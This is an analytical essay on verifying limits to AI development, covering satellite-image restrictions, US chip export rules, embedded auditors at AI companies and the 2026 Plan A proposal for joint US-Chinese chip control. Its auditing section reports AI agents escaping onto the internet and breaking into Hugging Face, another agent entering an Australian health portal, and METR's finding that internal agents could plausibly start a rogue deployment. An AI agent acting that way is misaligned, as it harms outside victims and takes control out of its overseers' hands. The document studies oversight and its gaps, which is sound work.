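On 6 March 2025, Ukraine lost access to an American government portal for commercial satellite images. The United States had just stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, and the agency that runs the portal told ABC News that it was following the administration's directive (Seyler, 2025). Maxar, which supplied many of the images, said in a statement carried by Arab News that the government had made the decision. On 11 March, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. Access began to return the next day, according to Euromaidan Press' *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine* (2025).

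Breaking Defense (2025) reported that during the suspension Ukraine could still buy images directly from the companies, and that the companies could still photograph Ukraine. The American government can legally restrict commercial imaging, a power known as "shutter control", but industry sources said it had never used this power to block sales abroad. Ukraine also had access to Finnish radar satellites, and France said it was sharing intelligence. The six-day suspension was too short to show how well these sources would have replaced American images. We also can't tell how much the suspension influenced Ukraine's decision, because the United States had paused military aid and other intelligence at the same time.

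The restrictions during the 2026 war with Iran lasted much longer. Planet Labs, an American company with more than 200 satellites, first delayed new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by four days. On 9 March it extended the delay to 14 days and the area to all of Iran. Vantor, formerly Maxar, limited who could order or buy images of parts of the region. Both companies said no government had ordered the restrictions, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*.

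In April Planet withheld its images of the region indefinitely at the American government's request, including those taken since 9 March, according to *'It probably will start a precedent'*. By early July it was restoring them, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). But in November the New York Times reported new pressure on satellite companies to withhold detailed images of conflict zones, as summarized in Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026).

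American officials wanted the images restricted because they feared that Iran was using them to aim at American bases, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026). But the images also helped outsiders check what the United States was doing. On 28 February a strike badly damaged a school in the Iranian city of Minab, where Iran says 175 people died. Satellite images were key to establishing what the strike had hit, and a preliminary assessment found that the United States had probably carried it out, according to CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026). Restricting such images can protect both soldiers from attack and a government from scrutiny, and outsiders without access to the images cannot tell which purpose mattered more.

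Planet is a private company, but the American government is one of its largest customers. Farrell and Newman emphasize legal authority over a hub, but here a request from an important customer was apparently enough. An informal request may even be harder to resist than an order, because the company's other customers have no order to challenge in court.

A similar blackout would do less harm to data center monitoring. A large data center usually takes a year or more to build, so withholding images for four months would delay its discovery but probably not prevent it. The delay would matter much more if A accused E of moving chips out of a building last week, since B, C and D could not check the accusation before deciding whether to punish E.

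### Conditions that follow a chip abroad

American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, and American law claims authority over many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. The United States can therefore set conditions on who uses a chip long after it is sold.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case. The Chinese buyer had to verify its customers' identities and show that it had adequate security, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first.

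The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require advanced chips sold abroad to report their location. It will lapse if this Congress does not pass it before the term ends in early January 2027. Nvidia has developed tracking software that customers can choose to install. This may help an honest operator notice missing chips, but a smuggler can choose not to install it.

China has treated such plans as a threat. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, and pointed to American calls for tracking functions. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors or kill switches. The regulator published no technical proof, and the accusation also served the interests of Chinese chip makers. But China's concern is reasonable even if the H20 had no backdoors, because a government that can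 order a supplier to add tracking can also order it to add other functions. The Chinese government generally argues that the United States stretches the idea of national security to hold back China's development.

The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November 2026 extends American control to computing that Chinese companies rent in other countries. A supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center anywhere in the world will give companies from China or other restricted countries more than 12 million units of total processing performance (a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with). This equals about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A data center of that size is far too small for the satellite classifier to find, so business records could reveal rentals that images would not.

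The rule can apply to chips that are already installed. If a data center in Malaysia starts renting enough of them to a Chinese company, its operator needs American permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exporters must also keep records of how foreign data centers check who owns their customers. If a data center refuses to provide this information, its supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The threat of losing chips gives the United States information about who rents computing power around the world.

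The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials think chips are likely to be diverted. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report monthly. A monitoring agreement on these terms would hold companies from the country that controls the chip supply to a lighter standard than other companies.

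The Commerce Department may not have all the power it claims. It had advised that selling computing capacity was outside its export rules, and it had supported a bill to bring such sales under them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this history and signs of disagreement inside the government, since the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the rule. In Farrell and Newman's terms, the United States controls the hub but may lack some of the domestic legal authority to use it this way.

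### Allies under the same rules

A day before the rule came out, the United States and nine other governments signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. All ten belong to Pax Silica, a group that the United States and six partners founded in December 2025. The State Department said at the time that the group was "not about isolating others," according to LatestLY's *US Forms Pax Silica with Allies* (2025). When India joined in February, the American official in charge said the members were rejecting "weaponized dependency," as CIOL's *India Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica Coalition* (2026) reports.

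The text reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) commits its signatories to set up working groups and calls for cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies." Each government therefore keeps its own rules, so on paper the arrangement looks more like one among equals than a central authority.

But membership did not exempt countries from American rules. The day after Singapore signed the declaration, it appeared on the list of countries that need licenses. The United Arab Emirates also signed, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a new license requirement for the country, with exceptions for approved companies. Israel was a founding member, but its chip designers cannot qualify as "authorized" under the rule. Unless the United States has already approved them, their manufacturing faces immediate disruption.

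The United States also depends on its partners, relying on factories in Taiwan for most of its advanced AI chips and on a single Dutch company for the most advanced machines in those factories. Taiwan and the Netherlands could punish the United States by withholding the chips or the machines. This would be distributed enforcement, but each would risk losing business and perhaps military protection. So far, the Netherlands has mostly tightened export controls on China under American pressure.

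### How fast others can find substitutes

Farrell and Newman expect states to look for alternatives once someone uses a network against them. Whether a state should build one in advance depends on how likely it thinks a cutoff is. Suppose E would lose 10 a year without A's chips, and a substitute would take four years and cost 15 to build. If E waits until A cuts it off, it loses 4 × 10 + 15 = 55. If it builds now, while A is still supplying it, it loses 15. Building now has the lower expected cost if E thinks the chance of a cutoff is above 15/55, or about 27%. E is likely to raise its estimate every time A cuts off somebody else, which gives E more reason to build a substitute and weakens A's future leverage.

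Attempts to replace the financial network have had mixed results. In 2019 France, Germany and Britain set up a channel for trade with Iran that would avoid American sanctions. It completed only one transaction, for medical goods, before its owners closed it in 2023, because companies would not risk their American business to use it. Russia started its own bank messaging system after Western governments threatened in 2014 to cut the country off from SWIFT. The system helped Russian banks keep domestic payments going when the European Union disconnected several of them from SWIFT in 2022, but few foreign banks use it.

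Satellite images are easier to replace. Airbus sells images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters, and China's Jilin-1 fleet has more than 100 satellites. In 2025 the US State Department accused the company behind Jilin-1 of supplying the Houthi movement in Yemen with images for attacks on ships. The company denied this. If the accusation is true, even a small armed group could get around American restrictions.

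Satellite images still vary in quality and coverage. The European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images of most land every few days, with pixels 10 meters wide. A square building of 18,500 square meters would be about 14 pixels across, but a typical cooling tower would be smaller than one pixel. Anyone could watch a large building go up without seeing the equipment that marks it as a data center. Planet photographs nearly all land every day, and few other suppliers can. During the 2026 restrictions, a government with money and contacts could probably have bought detailed images of a particular place elsewhere, but a research group that used Planet's images to search whole countries would have had more difficulty replacing them.

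Advanced chips are much harder to replace. In June 2025 a senior American export official, who had a reason to make American controls look effective, estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. That would add only about 1% to the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's count, even if every Huawei chip were as good. Production has probably grown since. Huawei reportedly planned to make around 600,000 of its main AI chip in 2026, which would still be only about 3% of that count.

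The November rule is also evidence that Chinese chips still fall short. Its main purpose is to stop companies in China from renting large amounts of American computing power, and they would have little reason to rent it if Chinese chips met their needs. Farrell and Newman trace China's push for its own chips to 2018, when the United States cut off the telecommunications company ZTE. Eight years later, China's own chip supply is growing but only partly replaces American supply.

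China has also used its own chokepoint. It refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that many electronic and military products need. In September 2025 the United States extended its export blacklist to any company at least half owned by blacklisted firms. The following month, China announced sweeping new controls on rare earths. After trade talks, the United States suspended its ownership rule until 10 November 2026 (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*), and China suspended its new controls. The two states, each with a strong chokepoint, reached this truce without any authority above them.

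### Leverage and rule

*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) says that owning a network gives the owner "a bargaining advantage over others." This is less power than a central overseer has, because a state under pressure can refuse to comply and accept the consequences. Iran, for example, lost access to SWIFT in 2012 and kept enriching uranium until it got a deal. After the United States abandoned that deal, Iran expanded its program.

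The same owner can have very different amounts of power over different states. The United States and China each have leverage over the other, but Malaysia has little with which to retaliate against the United States. The United States writes the chip rule, decides who gets a license, and can impose import restrictions or blacklist companies if a country tolerates evasion. In this industry, it is fairly close to being a central overseer of Malaysia. But Malaysia still governs itself and could buy Chinese chips if enough were available. In November its trade minister said that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, so the Malaysian government will have its own data about them.

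These American controls are meant to protect an advantage over China, so they are not evidence of whether equals would comply better with a mutual limit, but they illustrate what A could do with the same powers inside an agreement. A could punish E for a real violation without waiting for the others, which might make the limit more credible. A could also threaten E over an unrelated trade dispute, or ignore a violation by a friend.

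An agreement on AI could make this problem worse by restricting substitutes. To catch secret training runs, the five states might require that every advanced chip come from a registered factory and go to a registered building. If E then built its own factory to escape A's control, the others might see this as preparation for cheating. E would need either the right to build its own registered factories or an equal say over the register and the licenses. Otherwise the agreement would remove the alternatives that keep A from using its leverage to rule the others.

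## Who audits AI companies, and what the auditors can see

American export rules let one government demand records from data centers around the world, but those records reveal little about how an AI company trains its models or whether it can control them. A limit on AI development would have to cover training and control too. A few companies hold most of the evidence on both, and outsiders see it only if a company shares it or the law requires it to.

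Four kinds of auditor examine AI companies today.

| Auditor | Access | Who pays | Who controls publication | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company itself | Everything it has recorded | The company | The company | Only over its own staff |
| Private evaluators | What the company agrees to | Donors or the company | Usually the evaluator, after the company's redactions | None |
| Government institutes | Mostly what the company agrees to | Taxpayers | The institute, within agreed terms | Usually none |
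| Regulators | What the law lets them demand | Taxpayers or fees | The regulator, under secrecy rules | Fines and court orders |

Government institutes often have no more access than private evaluators. OpenAI wrote in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given early versions of its o3 model to outside assessors, and that it had worked with the American and British AI safety institutes as well as private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. A government institute may know more about classified threats than a nonprofit does, but a company can refuse it just as easily if no law gives it a right of access.

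Access also cannot make up for weak tests. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research said it is difficult to learn much about a model's behavior in other settings from test results.

### METR's report on four companies

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In late 2025 it announced that it would assess each AI company as a whole, partly with information it requested from the companies, and combine the results into public assessments of the industry (METR, 2025).

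METR published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without human knowledge.

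METR sent four rival companies a questionnaire. This is an easy way to get comparable answers, but a company can answer honestly and still be wrong about its own systems. The companies could also have material redacted. A single employee carried out the report's embedded exercise, which tested what an outsider could learn from the inside.

METR can collect information that the four rivals would never share with one another, much like the intermediaries in the cartels that Sugaya and Wolitzky study. The public and the rivals then learn something about the industry without learning any company's secrets, provided that METR can detect false answers.

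### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with ongoing, "employee-like" access. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately, and Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI.

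Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The objection about authority is more serious, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

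On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) noted that nobody had settled how to fund the evaluators, how much they would see or whom they would report to.

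The companies have since settled some of this themselves, in quite different ways. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms Anthropic announced in October. OpenAI's terms are in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, both published in November.

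| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people, from October 2026 | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and approved employees | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many transcripts |
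| Publication | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | OpenAI can request redactions, and no results on internal-only models may appear |

Anthropic gives METR its most generous terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish. Reuters reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

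OpenAI's program is narrower than what Altman promised, and Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Apollo Research may not publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

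In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the program falls short of the pledge. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models seems the most damaging restriction, because a company usually has not released its newest and least understood models. Transluce will at least give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

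Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI fired three people who had worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, evaluators who depend on candid conversations with employees will probably have fewer of them.

### What the public learns from an evaluator with deep access

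METR had already begun a separate study of Anthropic on 12 August and worked there until 29 October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speedup to using AI in research, though it was very unsure of this number too.

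Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and list much of what was missing, but readers cannot check its reasoning. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this drawback in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

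McCandlish's argument is plausible, and it resembles the reason states give for keeping inspectors out. But accepting it lets the company being audited decide which evidence is too dangerous to share. Without the total research transparency that some people propose, rivals would have to trust METR's verdict much as they would an AI inspector that reports only "pass" or "fail".

There is some evidence that METR uses its freedom. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, covers Anthropic's August assessment. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic evidently did not stop METR from publishing this unwelcome conclusion, though a finding that could delay a profitable model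 would be a harder test of METR's freedom.

### Two incidents that outsiders learned about late

Self-assessment can fail even when a company hides nothing, because it may not know what its own systems have done. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the agents took over 17,000 actions, and Hugging Face reported the attack to the police. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July.

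Hugging Face, the victim, therefore raised the alarm before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. This was a "fire alarm" in Koremenos and Raustiala's sense, and it worked because Hugging Face had its own records and needed nobody's permission to publish. Hugging Face could detect the attack but couldn't tell who was behind it, because OpenAI held that evidence.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research then investigated inside OpenAI. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They left much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much material, though they described the agents' judgment as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.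 AI made it possible to search the records in six days, but the investigators could have relied on it less if they had had more time and people.

In the second incident, which took longer to emerge, an OpenAI agent gained access in June to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Unlike Hugging Face, the government apparently heard of the intrusion from the company whose agent carried it out.

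OpenAI took roughly two months to find out, a delay that better monitoring of its agents could have shortened. It then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the victim, depending on when in August it found out. Monitoring could not have shortened this second delay, but a legal deadline might have. Embedded evaluators could help with both delays if they can read the agents' logs and warn victims directly, but a right to publish a report months later would not be enough.

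Two incidents are too few to generalize from, and outsiders are more likely to learn of incidents that harm someone who notices. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested that claim.

### Who can compel an answer

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the European Union's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model through the developer's interfaces or to the source code. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No private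 evaluator has comparable powers, though the Commission still needs staff who can understand the material it obtains.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and state how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but the law does not require them to hire any. They must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. The definition centers on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so an intrusion like the one in Australia might not count.

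Prosecutors and regulators can also demand evidence after something has gone wrong. California can seek OpenAI's internal records through its lawsuit, and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, has opened an inquiry into several AI companies. They can obtain evidence that no company would volunteer, but courts are slow, and a dispute among states over a training run might need an answer within weeks.

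### Several auditors who depend on one company

OpenAI chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for its November program. Having four auditors does much less to distribute monitoring if they can all fail for the same reason.

If three auditors each have an independent 70% chance of finding a hidden problem, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.3³, or 97%. But if 20% of the time the company leaves the crucial evidence out of what it shows all three, whether by mistake or on purpose, the chance falls to about 78%, and adding more auditors could not raise it above 80%.

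OpenAI decides what each of the four auditors may see. If it withholds a file from both Apollo Research and Transluce, they cannot learn what the file contains by comparing notes. METR also works inside Anthropic, so it can at least notice when one company withholds something that the other provides.

Funding can create the same problem. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. A nonprofit that loses a fee can look for another donor, but only OpenAI can give it access to OpenAI's unreleased models.

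The AI models that auditors use are another possible point of failure. If three auditors have the same model read a million transcripts, they will all miss whatever it misses. Using a model made by the company under audit would be worse, because the same training mistakes could cause bad behavior in the audited model and keep the auditing model from noticing it. Auditors could use models from several developers and have people reread a random sample of the transcripts.

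OpenAI's four evaluators therefore fall well short of distributed enforcement. They can detect problems and publish some of them, but they cannot impose penalties, and one company controls all their access. Hugging Face was a more independent source of evidence, although it was not trying to audit anyone. Hardware checks might eventually provide evidence that also does not depend on what a company chooses to show.

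### When the audited choose and pay

Researchers know much more about auditors in older industries. Investors used to pay for bond ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. In the years when only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's. The gap disappeared once Standard & Poor's charged issuers too, because its ratings rose.

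Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that as a third credit rating agency, Fitch, gained market share, the other two issued higher ratings, which predicted defaults less well. If companies can choose who audits them, competition may reward lenient auditors.

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from Gujarat in India, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment run with the state's environmental regulator. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, when the true share was 59%. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other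 people repeat some of the measurements.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants themselves cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The audits were also backed by a regulator that could punish polluters. Measuring smoke is much easier than judging whether an AI model would deceive its developer, so repeated AI audits may disagree even when the auditors are honest.

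METR evaluates Anthropic unpaid, an attempt to avoid the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its auditor. But Anthropic pays Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in it or depend on it financially or operationally. METR may meet the financial part of this test, but any embedded evaluator depends on the company for access.

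AI companies could instead pay into a common fund. A public body would use it to pay randomly assigned evaluators and have a second team repeat part of the work. Rotating evaluators would also limit the friendships and loyalties that Gyges worries about, but it would lose some of their expertise, which is scarce. METR spent about eleven weeks studying Anthropic and changed its mind several times about what might slow the company down. A new team every year would spend much of its time learning what the previous team already knew.

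Public auditors do not all apply the same standard. In the United States, federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Because the schedule was fixed, banks could not wait for the milder examiner, and comparing the two showed how lenient the state supervisors were.

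Even if a national regulator is independent of the AI companies it audits, it is not independent of its own government, which matters for an agreement between states. If state A's regulator audits A's companies and sends the results to B, C, D and E, the other four are relying on A's assessment of itself. They could ask for a second audit by evaluators from another state, picked by lot, but A would then have to let a rival's experts into its most advanced laboratories.

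## The 2026 dispute over Plan A for joint US-Chinese chip control

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that studies where AI is heading, proposed that the United States and China open their AI research to each other and give each other the power to shut down their AI chips. The group's *AI 2040: Plan A* describes year by year how such a deal might work. In this story the two governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040.

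Plan A mainly aims to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves faster and faster. It warns that people could lose control of such systems, or that whoever controlled them could control everyone else. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan holds that people can slow superintelligence down but cannot prevent it.

### What the plan would set up

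In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander explains that the US and Chinese governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones and move nearly all of them into licensed data centers that both could audit. Chip factories, their customers and data centers would have to register and accept inspections. Alexander wrote some of the plan's text but is not listed as an author.

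Plan A estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. If so, about 300,000 of the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's count would stay hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten put the upper limit at around a million. Plan A calculates that a secret project with the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. If it underestimates the number of hidden chips or the speed of secret research, the deal has less time to work.

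Companies would also have to publish nearly everything about how they develop AI, which Plan A calls total research transparency. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a public website that would show in real time what the research data centers are doing. Computers that serve customers would stay private, and companies would not have to release their models' weights. This would be a shared signal, because everyone would get the same evidence at once.

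Kokotajlo prefers total transparency to monthly visits by government auditors, because a company could do forbidden work between visits or disguise it as safety research. A rival company's engineers might recognize the disguise and would be glad to expose it. Some of his coauthors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough. He thinks total transparency is probably the part of the plan least likely to happen, but he would still be very happy with several independent auditors who could verify companies' answers.

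Other countries would receive a share of the world's compute if they joined. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* gives the scenario's 2040 shares as 35% for the United States, 20% for China and 45% for all other countries. The other countries would have much less say than their 45% share suggests. Alexander describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers."

The most unusual part of Plan A is "mutually assured compute destruction." If the deal collapsed after several years, both countries would have far more chips than when they signed it, and could race to superintelligence much faster. Plan A therefore proposes that each country be able to destroy the other's new data centers. Each country's chips would keep running only while they received codes from the other. The United States would also build its new data centers in a country such as Mongolia, and China would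 build its own in a country such as Canada, so that the rival could seize them without attacking the owner's home territory.

A country that destroyed its rival's chips could expect to lose its own. Kokotajlo wants that loss to be large enough that no country uses the threat in a tariff dispute, but small enough that a frightened government would still accept it.

### Recommendations and forecasts

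Plan A recommends slowing AI research, making it transparent, spreading AI among many companies and countries, and keeping the growth in computing power reversible. The AI Futures Project calls Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction," but much of the story predicts what would follow if governments adopted its main recommendations. Kokotajlo is not committed to details such as Canada and Mongolia, or to the concessions each side would make.

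The story assumes that American leaders make good decisions, but its authors tried to have every other country act in its own interest. They predict that China would agree to joint chip control because it is behind in AI and would gain from a tie. One critic doubts this because China leads in many industries and may not believe that being a few months behind in AI threatens its future.

The predictions also include very fast economic growth and a payment to every citizen from the profits. Some items combine prediction and recommendation. For example, Plan A recommends sharing this payment with people abroad but predicts, without endorsing it, that Americans would receive more than foreigners.

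The authors estimate a 5% to 20% chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it. Even if governments did, the authors estimate a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe. Kokotajlo calls this "playing Russian roulette with everyone" and defends the plan only as less dangerous than the alternatives. He also says he would now have the United States regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same.

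### Whether the plan spreads power

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he is most frustrated by the misconception that Plan A would create a global regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies, and other countries could see the results and object. He thinks the main danger comes from a single company or government with much better AI than everyone else. If companies published their methods and nobody could race ahead, those behind would catch up. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader.

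Publication would also let outsiders check whether a company or president had secretly trained an AI system to be loyal to them. Kokotajlo compares this to the ingredient list on packaged food. He claims only that it would make secret preparations harder for a president who wanted to become a dictator, not that it would stop one.

Alexander (2026) defends Plan A's chip rules in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He notes that American factories that make addictive medicines such as Xanax, and the pharmacies that buy from them, already have to register and accept inspections, and most people hardly notice. He estimates that Plan A would raise the chip industry's regulatory burden from average to about the 95th percentile of American industries. The rules would cover data centers and expensive specialized chips, so nobody would need a license for a laptop. He also points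 out that the American government imposed several strict rules on chip exports in January 2026 without an outcry about tyranny.

The comparison works well for registration and inspections, but no foreign government can shut down every Xanax factory in the United States. Losing one medicine would also do far less damage than losing the computers that run much of the economy. Alexander's argument therefore addresses the fear of domestic surveillance better than the fear that a rival government could shut down those computers.

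### No agreed way to settle disputes

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, one of the most detailed critiques, argues that Plan A is only half an agreement because it explains how governments would monitor one another and how they could destroy one another's chips, but not how they would decide what to forbid.

In the scenario's example, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works, which could be very valuable but could also undo the methods that keep AI systems safe. Other countries notice at once because research is public. In the scenario, countries forbid a practice if a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout," generally agrees that it is unsafe. *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that countries sign agreements partly to avoid settling every dispute by strength. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a procedure for trade disputes.

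Kokotajlo expects the countries to "yell at each other and bargain." If China's regulator allowed the research, the United States could threaten tariffs, and would destroy chips only if it were terrified. He hopes a more formal process with technical experts will develop later. Replying to the critique, one of the plan's authors said they would welcome a better procedure, and that transparency and mutual vulnerability would be an improvement even without one.

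The reply is reasonable as a comparison with having no deal. It is less convincing as a reason to sign, because a government would want to know how to avoid losing its data centers before putting them at a rival's mercy. Like Hadfield and Weingast's two buyers, the governments could see everything and still disagree about what counted as wrong.

Critics also fear that a country could use the switch for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain an advantage after both countries lost their chips. An unstable president could cut off the other side's codes on impulse. Nuclear deterrence has a fairly clear trigger because radar can detect incoming missiles, but governments might have to rely on experts who disagree to judge whether an AI experiment is dangerous.

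The authors answer that a government would be discouraged from such abuse because it would also suffer heavily. This should restrain a government that would suffer as much as its victim, but may not restrain one that expects to suffer much less.

### If one side breaks the deal

Forethought, a research group broadly sympathetic to the plan, worries more that nobody would use the switch when needed. It compares the growing stock of chips to dry tinder piled inside a city while a fire burns outside.

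By its calculation, the world's compute would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 (365/5² days) and 14 hours in 2040 (365/5⁴ days). Monitoring that took three days to detect a violation would be fast enough in 2033 but far too slow in 2040.

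Transparency would add to the danger. Companies would publish new methods even if governments then banned their use, so a country that broke the deal could use every banned method immediately. Transparency also helps cheaters in Sugaya and Wolitzky's model of cartels.

Even if China detected an American violation in time, it might not respond. Forethought points out that, as in nuclear deterrence, China would be discouraged from destroying American data centers because the United States would then destroy China's. The United States might also have copied its new AI system elsewhere before China acted, in which case China would lose its own data centers without removing the threat.

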